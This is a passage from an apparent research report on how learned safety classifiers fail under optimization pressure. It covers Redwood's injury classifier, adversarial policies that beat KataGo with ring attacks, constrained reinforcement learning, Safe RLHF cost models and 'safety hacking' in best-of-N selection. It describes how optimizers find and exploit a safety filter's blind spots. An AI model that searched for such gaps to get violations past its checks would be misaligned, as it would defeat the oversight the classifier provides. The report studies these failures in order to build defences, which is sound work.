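Redwood's first announcement was more optimistic than the results justified. In September 2022, Ziegler published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that he regretted the tone of the announcement.

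The post also reports that a colleague found another blatant miss in about 40 minutes, this time with exploding eyes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. When the team raised the cutoff from 0.2% to 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two-thirds of them as injurious. Training had apparently raised the scores of such snippets just enough for the 0.2% threshold to catch more of them, without teaching the classifier to identify them as injurious.

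dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from telltale signs of the contractors' rewriting, such as their repeated tricks. A classifier can learn to distrust odd wording and be no better at spotting an injury in normal prose. The proposed remedies are to train on the most blatant failures and to retrain after every small batch of new ones, so that contractors soon run out of old tricks. (Other researchers have tried repeated rounds of attack and defence on Go programs.) The post doesn't treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have led to better results.

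It also distinguishes a model that doesn't understand a sentence from one that understands and does harm anyway. Ziegler wanted to study the second problem, but the injury task mostly produced the first. The distinction matters less for a boundary classifier, because a planner can exploit a misunderstanding as easily as any other error, and the patient is harmed either way.

In the comments, a reader reported that GPT-3 recognized the injury in the exploding-eyes snippet when asked to go through the text step by step, but not when asked outright. A Redwood researcher replied that this was unsurprising, because the team had found the snippet by attacking a different model, and that the important question was how easily the same tools would find a failure in GPT-3. The reply seems right, and it applies to any fixed collection of known violations, because a new boundary classifier might reject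 all of them and still accept just as many others.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt published in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly". He said the methods made the classifier somewhat more robust but not hugely so, and he called the definition of failure "dumb and fake". He also pointed out that attackers in real life don't usually get a tool that shows them which words to change. A planner that learns from the classifier's scores has something close to such a tool.

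### No automated search and no reason to injure

Only people succeeded in finding the classifier's misses. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to find them, but they had no automatic way to check whether a snippet was really injurious. They instead rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers' outputs differed widely. Often these were harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the model's snippets varied little.

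This failure is not very reassuring. An attacker looking for misses has to know what an injury is, but a planner only has to find a high-reward plan that the classifier accepts.

The experiment also didn't reward injuries. The filter took the first acceptable sentence, whatever its quality. When the team chose among trained classifiers, they used thresholds that kept the KL divergence between filtered and unfiltered sentences to 0.5, which is less optimization pressure than picking the best of four sentences.

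In the worked example, the final filter let through about 2.2 injuries per 100,000 sentences, roughly twice the assumed base rate. Choosing the most exciting of n accepted sentences can multiply the chance of an injury by at most n, so with 1,000 sentences the chance would be at most about 2.2%. With 100,000 sentences, this limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful, and about two of the sentences would contain injuries on average. Exciting sentences probably involve violence more often than dull ones, so one of those two could well be chosen. The paper reports no test of this kind, and its low error rate applies only to a generator with no preference for violence.

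### Model size, data and broader training

The injury classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to make far fewer mistakes but still have much the same kind of problem. Later experiments on other classifiers give some support to both expectations.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and attacked them with automated searches that added a short string of tokens to the end of a text without changing its correct label. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, although models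 of every size were at least 98% accurate on unaltered emails.

Increasing model size helped more reliably when combined with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, though they needed more computation. At every size Howe and colleagues compared, attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computation, so the attacker still had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough classifier would eventually take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

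*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical paper, found a clearer benefit from size in a simplified model of learning from examples in a prompt. For the same loss of ordinary performance, extra capacity reduced the damage from adversarial inputs more than adversarial training did, though it made the model more expensive to run. The mixed results on spam suggest that real classifiers don't always follow this pattern.

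More training data seems to help less than a larger model does, at least for images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers on pictures with distortions such as masks and changes of style. Classifiers trained on ten times as much data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often, and those with ten times as many parameters were fooled 13.4 points less often. At those rates, reducing the distortions' success rate from 20% to 10% would take about 1,500 times the data or about six times the parameters. The two effects are hard to separate, because the larger models had generally also trained on more data.

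Data quality also mattered. The most robust classifier was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as many images did not quite match it. This is encouraging for boundary classifiers, because nobody can label billions of violations, but people might be able to select a smaller set well. However, these distortions were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform against an optimizer searching for their mistakes.

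Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three classifiers on pictures partly covered by geometric masks. The protection carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours, although a change of colour would hardly affect a person's judgement. Redwood's classifier may have learned something similarly narrow when it learned to flag the contractors' style.

Training against several kinds of attack at once is a partial defense. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied reward models and models that rank search results. Their automated attack tried up to about 131,000 variants of a text to raise its score. Training against word substitutions left the models vulnerable to inserted sentences. Combining training methods protected the models better than any single method did, even against the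 attack that method was meant for. Weaker attacks made the models look more robust than they were, so search times measured with human contractors may also overstate robustness.

Tamber and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models. Unlike the injury experiment, this involved an optimizer that was rewarded directly for the classifier's mistakes. The language models exploited the adversarially trained reward models less than they exploited ordinary ones, and were better aligned with what people wanted. Adversarial training can therefore help against this kind of optimizer, at least when the optimizer maximizes the learned score itself.

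## Go programs that misjudge whether a group is safe

Redwood's labellers sometimes disagreed about what counts as an injury, and only people managed to find the classifier's mistakes. In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules determine whether a set of stones survives, and researchers have trained programs to find positions in which a far stronger program misjudges this.

### Groups, liberties and capture

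In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. Much of a player's skill lies in judging which groups are safe from capture.

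A secure group resembles an intact boundary because it keeps the opponent from taking the area behind it. But whether a group is safe doesn't depend on consent. Players often sacrifice stones deliberately, and the rules treat those stones like any others.

The rules of Go determine whether a group can survive, but working it out may take an impossible amount of calculation. In the March 2026 Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, says that people have rigorously solved the game only on boards of about 5 × 5. However, ordinary players can easily judge most of the positions that defeat KataGo.

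KataGo's neural network takes in a board position, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. During training it also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which amounts to judging whether each group is safe. The finished game supplies the label for this prediction. KataGo learns all this by playing against itself. Before each move, it also searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

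### An adversary that captures rings

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program called an adversary only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in games against that copy. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights, and it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It began against weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

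The finished adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, using 600 visits per move while KataGo used 4,096. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate.

In these games, the adversary makes a small group in an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the adversary captures the ring, often only one move before.

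Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned its method by studying the adversary's games. Using the method without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

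David Wu, KataGo's creator, recalls in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (under the username lightvector) that the weakness first came to light around 2020 or 2021 and that the other programs he tested shared it. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited it, although Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019.

Like Qwen's coding agent, the adversary found a weakness nobody had told it to look for, because training rewarded whatever worked. But it trained for more than 2,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) against a single opponent, so it is closer to a targeted search than to a planner that picks the best of many ordinary plans.

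### Why a ring confuses the network

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an essay about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network could pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works when the group has ends or branches, because the total stops there. In a ring, the network can keep passing the total around and count the same liberties again.

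Suppose a ring of 20 stones has 5 liberties. If each layer passes its liberty count on by one stone, 80 layers carry the count around the ring four times. The count then includes each liberty four times and reaches 20, so a group in serious danger looks very safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it has already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu estimated that large rings that are not otherwise safe occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so the better method would hardly ever have helped during training. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

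The evidence for Wu's theory is fairly good. He found that when he edited a position so that the ring no longer closed, KataGo usually judged it correctly, even if the group inside was still surrounded. The essay's objection to his theory was that KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since the closed ring is what causes the error. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal values in two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. Clear differences appeared at layer 26, in only a few channels, and later training against the attack changed those channels in a similar way.

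But convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly. With 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of its games to an adversary that had been trained further against it. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that neither side tends to create.

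The type of network may still make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) mixed convolutional and transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat their purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed one 24%. Both networks were small and learned from human games, and nobody retrained the adversary against either.

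By 2026, Wu was describing the problem more generally, as rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. One such rule concerns eyes, the enclosed empty points that help a group survive. An eye is usually false, meaning that it won't last, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a ring-shaped group called a two-headed dragon can live with two eyes that both look false, so a network that relies on such rules could also judge a safe ring to be unsafe. People misjudge the two-headed dragon at first too, Wu says, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

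### Training against the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-made positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

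Tseng and colleagues repeated the contest with later versions. A new ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the network from December 2023. The developers added positions from this attack to the training data, and by May 2024 its win rate had fallen to 3%. Another round of fine-tuning produced an adversary that steered KataGo into larger, more oblong rings, and it won 75% of games against the May network. (Tseng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning brought the attack on the hardened program from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence, but not how much search KataGo used.)

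That last round took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the roughly 41,500 used for all of KataGo's training. Someone who already had the earlier adversary could break the new defence with that much compute.

In its post-mortem on the injury classifier, Redwood recommended retraining after every small batch of new failures. Tseng and colleagues tried something similar, with nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo on games, 18% against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it practised on, at 256 visits. But the last adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits.

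They also trained a separate adversary that started from an early version of the original one and was not trained on the intermediate rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used for the final program. It also learned to capture rings, this time long ones, while leaving many of its own stones open to capture on the next move.

The table shows how often adversaries beat KataGo and the vision transformer. The computation for each adversary includes the computation used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

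| Defence | Adversary's computation, as a share of the program's | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
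| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's figure makes the attack look compute-intensive only because the transformer had so little training. Adapting the original adversary to it took about 410 additional GPU-days, still fewer than the 563 used to train the transformer.

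Each new version of KataGo could still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included the games against them. But the training didn't generalize reliably. A version that had mastered one kind of ring could lose to the next, although people find the different kinds about equally easy to handle. One commenter on the 2023 essay had predicted a different failure, in which the adversary would keep switching corners and KataGo would forget how to defend against rings in one corner while learning to defend against them in another.

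In a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post announcing these results, Wu explained why new attacks are so easy to find. Fights over rings differ in whether the ring has a large eye, a small one or none, whether its stones connect solidly, whether the group inside is alive, whether there is a second ring within the first, and so on. The features he lists allow several hundred combinations, even without counting the size of the ring or the exact number of liberties. An adversary only has to find one combination that KataGo misjudges and then has little reason to look for others, so nine rounds of training could easily miss most of them.

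Coercion probably varies at least as much. A patient may sign a form because a doctor is in a hurry, a relative is in the room, or refusing seems to mean losing a bed. A classifier trained on one of these cases may not recognize the others.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help. The training also left the final program weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

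### How far more search helps

Searching more made every version of KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, where the undefended program lost 97% of its games. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the undefended KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. The defended programs also needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of themselves.

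Search was better at correcting the mistake behind the "gift" attack, which Tseng and colleagues found. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A ring may take much longer to capture, but Wu points out that this whole mistake takes only two or three moves, so a modest search can reveal it.

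He also found that changing the rule about repetition did not change the network's predictions in these positions. Similar shapes are common in ordinary games, where the moves come in another order and the rule makes no difference, so the network had probably learned that the shape is harmless.

A boundary classifier could also simulate a plan's consequences before accepting it. This works in Go because a bad judgement eventually leads to a capture, which the program always detects. But a simulated patient vaccinated under anaesthetic might go home healthy, and then nothing later in the simulation would reveal the classifier's mistake.

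In the 2026 interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem unsolved because some rare combination of features can still fool it. KataGo has since changed its design, releasing a strong transformer network by August 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This claim is about ordinary analysis, and the older transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume that the new one could withstand an adversary trained against it.

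### A patch and a proof

Wang and colleagues' first adversary used a much simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules for computer play that KataGo was using, any stone still on the board counts as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, and those stones kept enough of KataGo's territory from counting that the adversary won. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

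A hand-written patch ended this by forbidding KataGo to pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits. But when Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the patched program, the new adversary learned to capture ring-shaped groups, much as Arbital's argument about forbidden plans would suggest.

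The patch needs a strict definition of KataGo's own territory, and the idea behind it comes from David Benson's 1976 paper *Life in the game of Go*. Benson's algorithm identifies groups that the opponent can never capture, even if their owner passes on every turn. To check Black's groups, it divides the points without a black stone into connected regions. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The algorithm then works as follows:

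1. Discard every group that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Discard every region that touches a discarded group.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. The remaining groups are unconditionally alive.

Here are two black groups in the bottom left corner of the board, where X is a black stone and a dot is an empty point:

```
2  X X X X        2  X X X X X
1  . X . X        1  . . . . X
   a b c d           a b c d e
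```

The group on the left has two vital regions, a1 and c1, and White would have to fill both to capture it. The usual rules forbid White from playing a1 while c1 is empty, because the stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing. They forbid c1 while a1 is empty for the same reason. The algorithm therefore accepts the group.

The group on the right is safe too, but the algorithm rejects it because it has only one vital region. If White plays b1 or c1, Black can play the other point and divide the space into two eyes, and the algorithm then accepts the group. Until then, the group's safety depends on Black's reply, but under Benson's definition, Black never replies. Many groups that players rightly consider safe fail the test for this reason.

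The proof that the algorithm never accepts an unsafe group extends the argument about a1 and c1. The first time White tries to fill the last empty point of a vital region, every black group around that region has another vital region that still contains an empty point, so the move captures nothing. White's own stones in the region would have no liberties left, so the move is illegal. The argument applies to groups of any shape, including rings.

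The groups that the algorithm accepts form a conservative safe set, which is meant to contain only safe states but may leave some safe ones out. The algorithm would be far too strict for choosing moves, since KataGo would have to treat most of its groups as doomed. This strictness matters little for deciding when to pass, because rejecting a safe group only makes the game a little longer. A hospital might likewise use a very strict written rule for routine vaccinations, where delay does little harm, but not for emergency surgery.

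Benson could write such a rule because capture is exactly defined and the board shows everything relevant to it. Consent has no exact definition, and a planner can fake signs of it.

### Evidence on natural abstractions

Go provides evidence against the hope that boundaries are a natural abstraction, which any good learner would pick up. Go has few concepts, and liberties are among the simplest. The 2023 essay's author had felt certain that strong programs would learn them robustly, and counted the ring attack against the hypothesis. One commenter argued that if every learner converges on natural abstractions, there should be no stable concept that is almost the same as liberties but slightly wrong. KataGo seems to have learned such a concept, and much weaker players were able to exploit the error.

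Wu replied that two simple concepts were available. One is the set of empty points next to a group. The other is a sum of the liberties found by moving from stone to stone, with some correction for points counted twice nearby. The first is more elegant mathematically, but the second is easier to compute, and the two almost always give the same result in ordinary games. Another commenter defended a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the natural concept exists but a learner finds it only if its designers aim for it. On that view, KataGo nearly learned the right concept and needed training that made it more robust.

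Training has brought KataGo closer, but after several years some errors remain. This makes the strong version of the hypothesis hard to defend, at least for networks that learn by self-play. The errors are less of a problem for the weaker version. But that version is less useful to someone building a boundary classifier, because they can't use it to tell when the classifier has learned the right concept.

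A boundary classifier built on a language model would start with what people have written about consent, whereas KataGo had to learn what a safe group is from examples alone. But the classifier would still have to apply that knowledge to plans that look routine.

Different Go programs share mistakes, as reward models do. Wu ran three others, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on positions with rings, and they made the same severe misjudgements as KataGo. The adversary trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These programs learned separately and, as the hypothesis predicts, converged on much the same concept, although that concept was wrong.

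## Reinforcement learning under learned safety constraints

KataGo optimizes for winning, and its estimates of which groups are safe only guide its search. A planner constrained by a learned boundary classifier would instead search for the highest-payoff plan that the classifier accepts. Researchers have studied this arrangement mostly in simulated robots, which have to finish a task without falling over or hitting anything, and more recently in language models.

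### Maximizing reward under a cost limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ χ

Here J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and χ is the limit on that cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assigns a cost of 1 to a catastrophic failure and 0 to everything else. A failure ends the attempt, so J_C(π) is the probability of failing. With χ = 0.03, at most three attempts in a hundred may fail on average.

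Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, and maximize

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − χ)

Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Developers therefore choose how much failure to tolerate instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a failure.

A "learned cost" can be a prediction of failures that sensors detect, or it can include a learned definition of failure. A robot's sensors register a fall, so a model only has to predict which actions lead to one. If it wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the robot soon falls and the model learns from the error. A model of agent boundaries also has to learn what counts as a violation, from labels or examples. If it wrongly accepts a violation, the environment provides no signal to correct it.

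Even the easier kind of learning tends to underestimate the cost of the actions a policy chooses. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and a model estimates each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. A policy that minimizes estimated cost picks the lowest of the ten estimates, which is about 0.23 on average. Under a limit of 0.5, that action looks safe, although all ten actions break the limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared a standard algorithm's cost estimates with the real costs over 100 test episodes and found severe underestimates and poor compliance with the limit. Reward makes the problem worse because underestimated costs let high-reward violations pass as safe (*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, 2026).

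Errors in reward estimates are easier to tolerate than errors in cost estimates. According to *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a reward estimate only has to rank the actions correctly, while a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed budget.

### A safe set that starts small

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a learner can get much of its constraint wrong and still behave almost perfectly. The paper uses a simulated "hovership" whose state and action are each a single number. Some states count as failures. In others, failure is already unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop in time. A safe action therefore has to lead to a state that still offers a safe action.

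The learner starts with a cautious estimate of which combinations of state and action are safe, and then repeats these steps:

1. Among the actions that the estimate permits, take the one closest to what an ordinary controller would do. If it permits none, take any action.
2. Observe what happens and update the estimate, including for similar combinations that nobody has tried.
3. After a failure, start again from a state that the estimate considers safe.

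After 20 short episodes the learner had collected 196 samples and entered the failure set four times, most recently in episode 15. Its final safe set was 43% smaller than the true one. Yet its actions differed from the best safe actions by only 2% of the action range on average, and by 10% at most. (The 2% measures a difference in actions, not lost reward.)

The missing 43% hardly mattered because the controller had little use for it. Massiani and colleagues define a critical set of unsafe actions whose value to the controller is at least that of the best safe action. They prove that a constraint produces the best safe policy exactly when it permits that policy's actions and excludes the whole critical set. The constraint may reject other safe actions and accept unsafe ones outside the critical set, since these have lower value than the best safe action.

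This is encouraging for boundary classifiers. In the hospital example, the critical set contains the violations that vaccinate at least as many people as the best harmless plan. A classifier is good enough if it rejects all of those violations and accepts the best harmless plan, even if it misclassifies other plans. The learner also doesn't need to search separately for its important mistakes, because it keeps trying critical actions until its estimate excludes them.

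But the critical set depends on the objective. Massiani and colleagues note that it changes whenever the controller's policy does. If the hospital next uses its planner to shorten waiting times, different violations become useful, such as discharging confused patients who haven't agreed to leave. A classifier that was accurate about vaccination may never have needed to be accurate about these violations.

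The hovership also learns from its failures. Four failures in a simulation harm no one, but in a hospital each would involve a real patient. The planner also might not learn from them, since a patient vaccinated under anaesthetic may never find out.

### Critics that overestimate danger

A safety critic is a model that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train theirs to overestimate this likelihood. Besides fitting the critic to observed failures, training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. As the policy departs further from recorded behaviour, the critic rates its actions as more dangerous.

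Before each step, the policy proposes up to 100 actions, and the robot takes the first one whose estimated danger is below a cutoff. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger, because a walking robot must act at every step. The injury filter for stories also allowed 100 attempts, but it could return nothing.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update of the policy, with high probability,

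P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

The symbols stand for the following:

- χ is the chosen limit and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate.
- Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger.
- δ is the largest KL divergence that one update may add.
- ε is the largest change in expected danger that the update makes in any state.
- γ, a number below 1, sets how much later events count.

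More caution, measured by Δ, allows more optimization, measured by δ. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the last term is about 1.4. That alone would make the limit useless, since no probability exceeds 1. An overestimate Δ of 0.014 cancels the term.

On five simulated robot tasks, this method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier ones, with comparable or better task performance. It still failed quite often early in training, even with χ set to 0, because the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

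The guarantee covers one small update at a time, and the critic trains on new data about real failures between updates. A frozen boundary classifier would have neither the guarantee nor the new data. After a hundred updates, the planner's behavior could be far from anything in the classifier's training data, with no visible failure, such as a fall, to reveal the problem.

Developers can also train several critics and add a penalty for disagreement, as with reward-model ensembles, but this doesn't remove errors that all the critics share. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar upper estimate of cost, which steers the policy towards actions whose costs are well known.

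Too much caution can keep an agent from doing its task. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small island on a grid without stepping into the water. Early penalties taught it that nearly every square was dangerous, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and didn't reliably reach the goal. When Mani and colleagues also gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it learned which squares were risky and crossed successfully. Nobody has a comparable measure of distance from the nearest boundary violation.

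### A guarantee from safe demonstrations

If failures are unacceptable even in training, a learner can rely on examples of safe behaviour. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a conservative set of policies from such examples and proves that every policy in it is safe. The demonstrators may have different goals, and the learner doesn't need to know them.

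The proof rests on one assumption about costs. Each policy π has a list f(π) of expected feature totals, such as time spent speeding or the number of crashes. Every hidden constraint has the form

φ · f(π) ≤ ξ

where the weights φ and the limit ξ are unknown. If two policies each satisfy this, so does any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs, because an average of two numbers below ξ is also below ξ. The safe set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrations, meaning every point that is some weighted average of them. Without further assumptions no larger set can carry the guarantee, since any policy outside the hull breaks some constraint that all the demonstrations satisfy.

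In a driving simulation, the method learned from demonstrations of cars turning left or right at a junction and was then tested on driving straight through. The policies it found were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. When the optimizer couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there. Methods that inferred a reward from the same demonstrations usually produced policies that avoided crashes, but these policies broke speed limits and didn't keep safe distances when doing so conflicted with the task.

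For boundaries, the assumption about costs can fail and lead the learner to accept a violation. Suppose the features are the share of patients sedated and the share vaccinated, and a hospital has demonstrated two safe policies. One sedates every patient for an operation and vaccinates nobody, which gives (1, 0). The other sedates nobody and vaccinates every patient with consent, which gives (0, 1). A third policy sedates half the patients, vaccinates them without consent while they are unconscious, and leaves the other half alone. Its feature values are (½, ½), halfway between the two demonstrations, so the learner accepts it.

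The proof is valid, but it assumes that harm adds up feature by feature, and this violation consists of a combination of features. Adding a third feature, the share of patients vaccinated while sedated, would fix the problem, because it is zero in both demonstrations and ½ in the new policy. But someone has to think of that feature first, and 500 basic features form 124,750 pairs, not counting combinations of three.

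The demonstrations also have to be safe, so any coercion missing from the hospital's records would become part of the safe set. Benson's algorithm avoids both problems because the rules of Go define capture exactly.

### Cost models for language models

No sensor measures the harm in a language model's answers, so developers train a cost model on human judgements. In *Safe RLHF* (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

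Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or below. That is hard to enforce in training, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, using an adjustable λ. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that often gave harmful answers and trained it in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers more helpful.

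True harm fell by a factor of about 20 under this learned constraint, even though the cost models in the second and third rounds misclassified around 15% of test answers. This is good evidence that an imperfect learned cost model can still be very useful.

The experiment by Dai and colleagues is weaker evidence about a fixed classifier, because they collected new answers and trained a new cost model in every round. From the second round, researchers also attacked the language model and added the prompts that succeeded to the data. The constraint was therefore repeatedly updated to cover behavior the optimizer had reached, much as the hovership's was.

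A model can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally give a disastrous answer, just as a rising average reward can hide one. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs, so that harmless answers can't offset a terrible one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence. Both methods rely on the cost model's scores, so neither would help with an answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless.

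Cost models can also be too strict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that training on comparisons forces the model to rate one of two harmless answers as worse. In one of its examples, such a model scores a safe answer at 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while a model trained on plain safe-or-unsafe labels scores it at 0.05. Plain labels would probably work better for agent boundaries too, since most pairs of hospital plans contain no violation.

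Constrained RLHF uses limits for a different purpose, to prevent reward overoptimization. Moskovitz et al. (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, keep each reward model's score within the range where it is still a useful proxy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one way to find that range, which is to train without the limits, note the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall, repeat this several times and use the most cautious result. Like early stopping, this needs a measure of true quality, which nobody has for agent boundaries.

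### Selection behind a learned filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) is the closest published test of this report's question, but it uses selection instead of training. Its method draws n answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer is actually unsafe, which corresponds to a violation that the agent-boundary classifier accepts.

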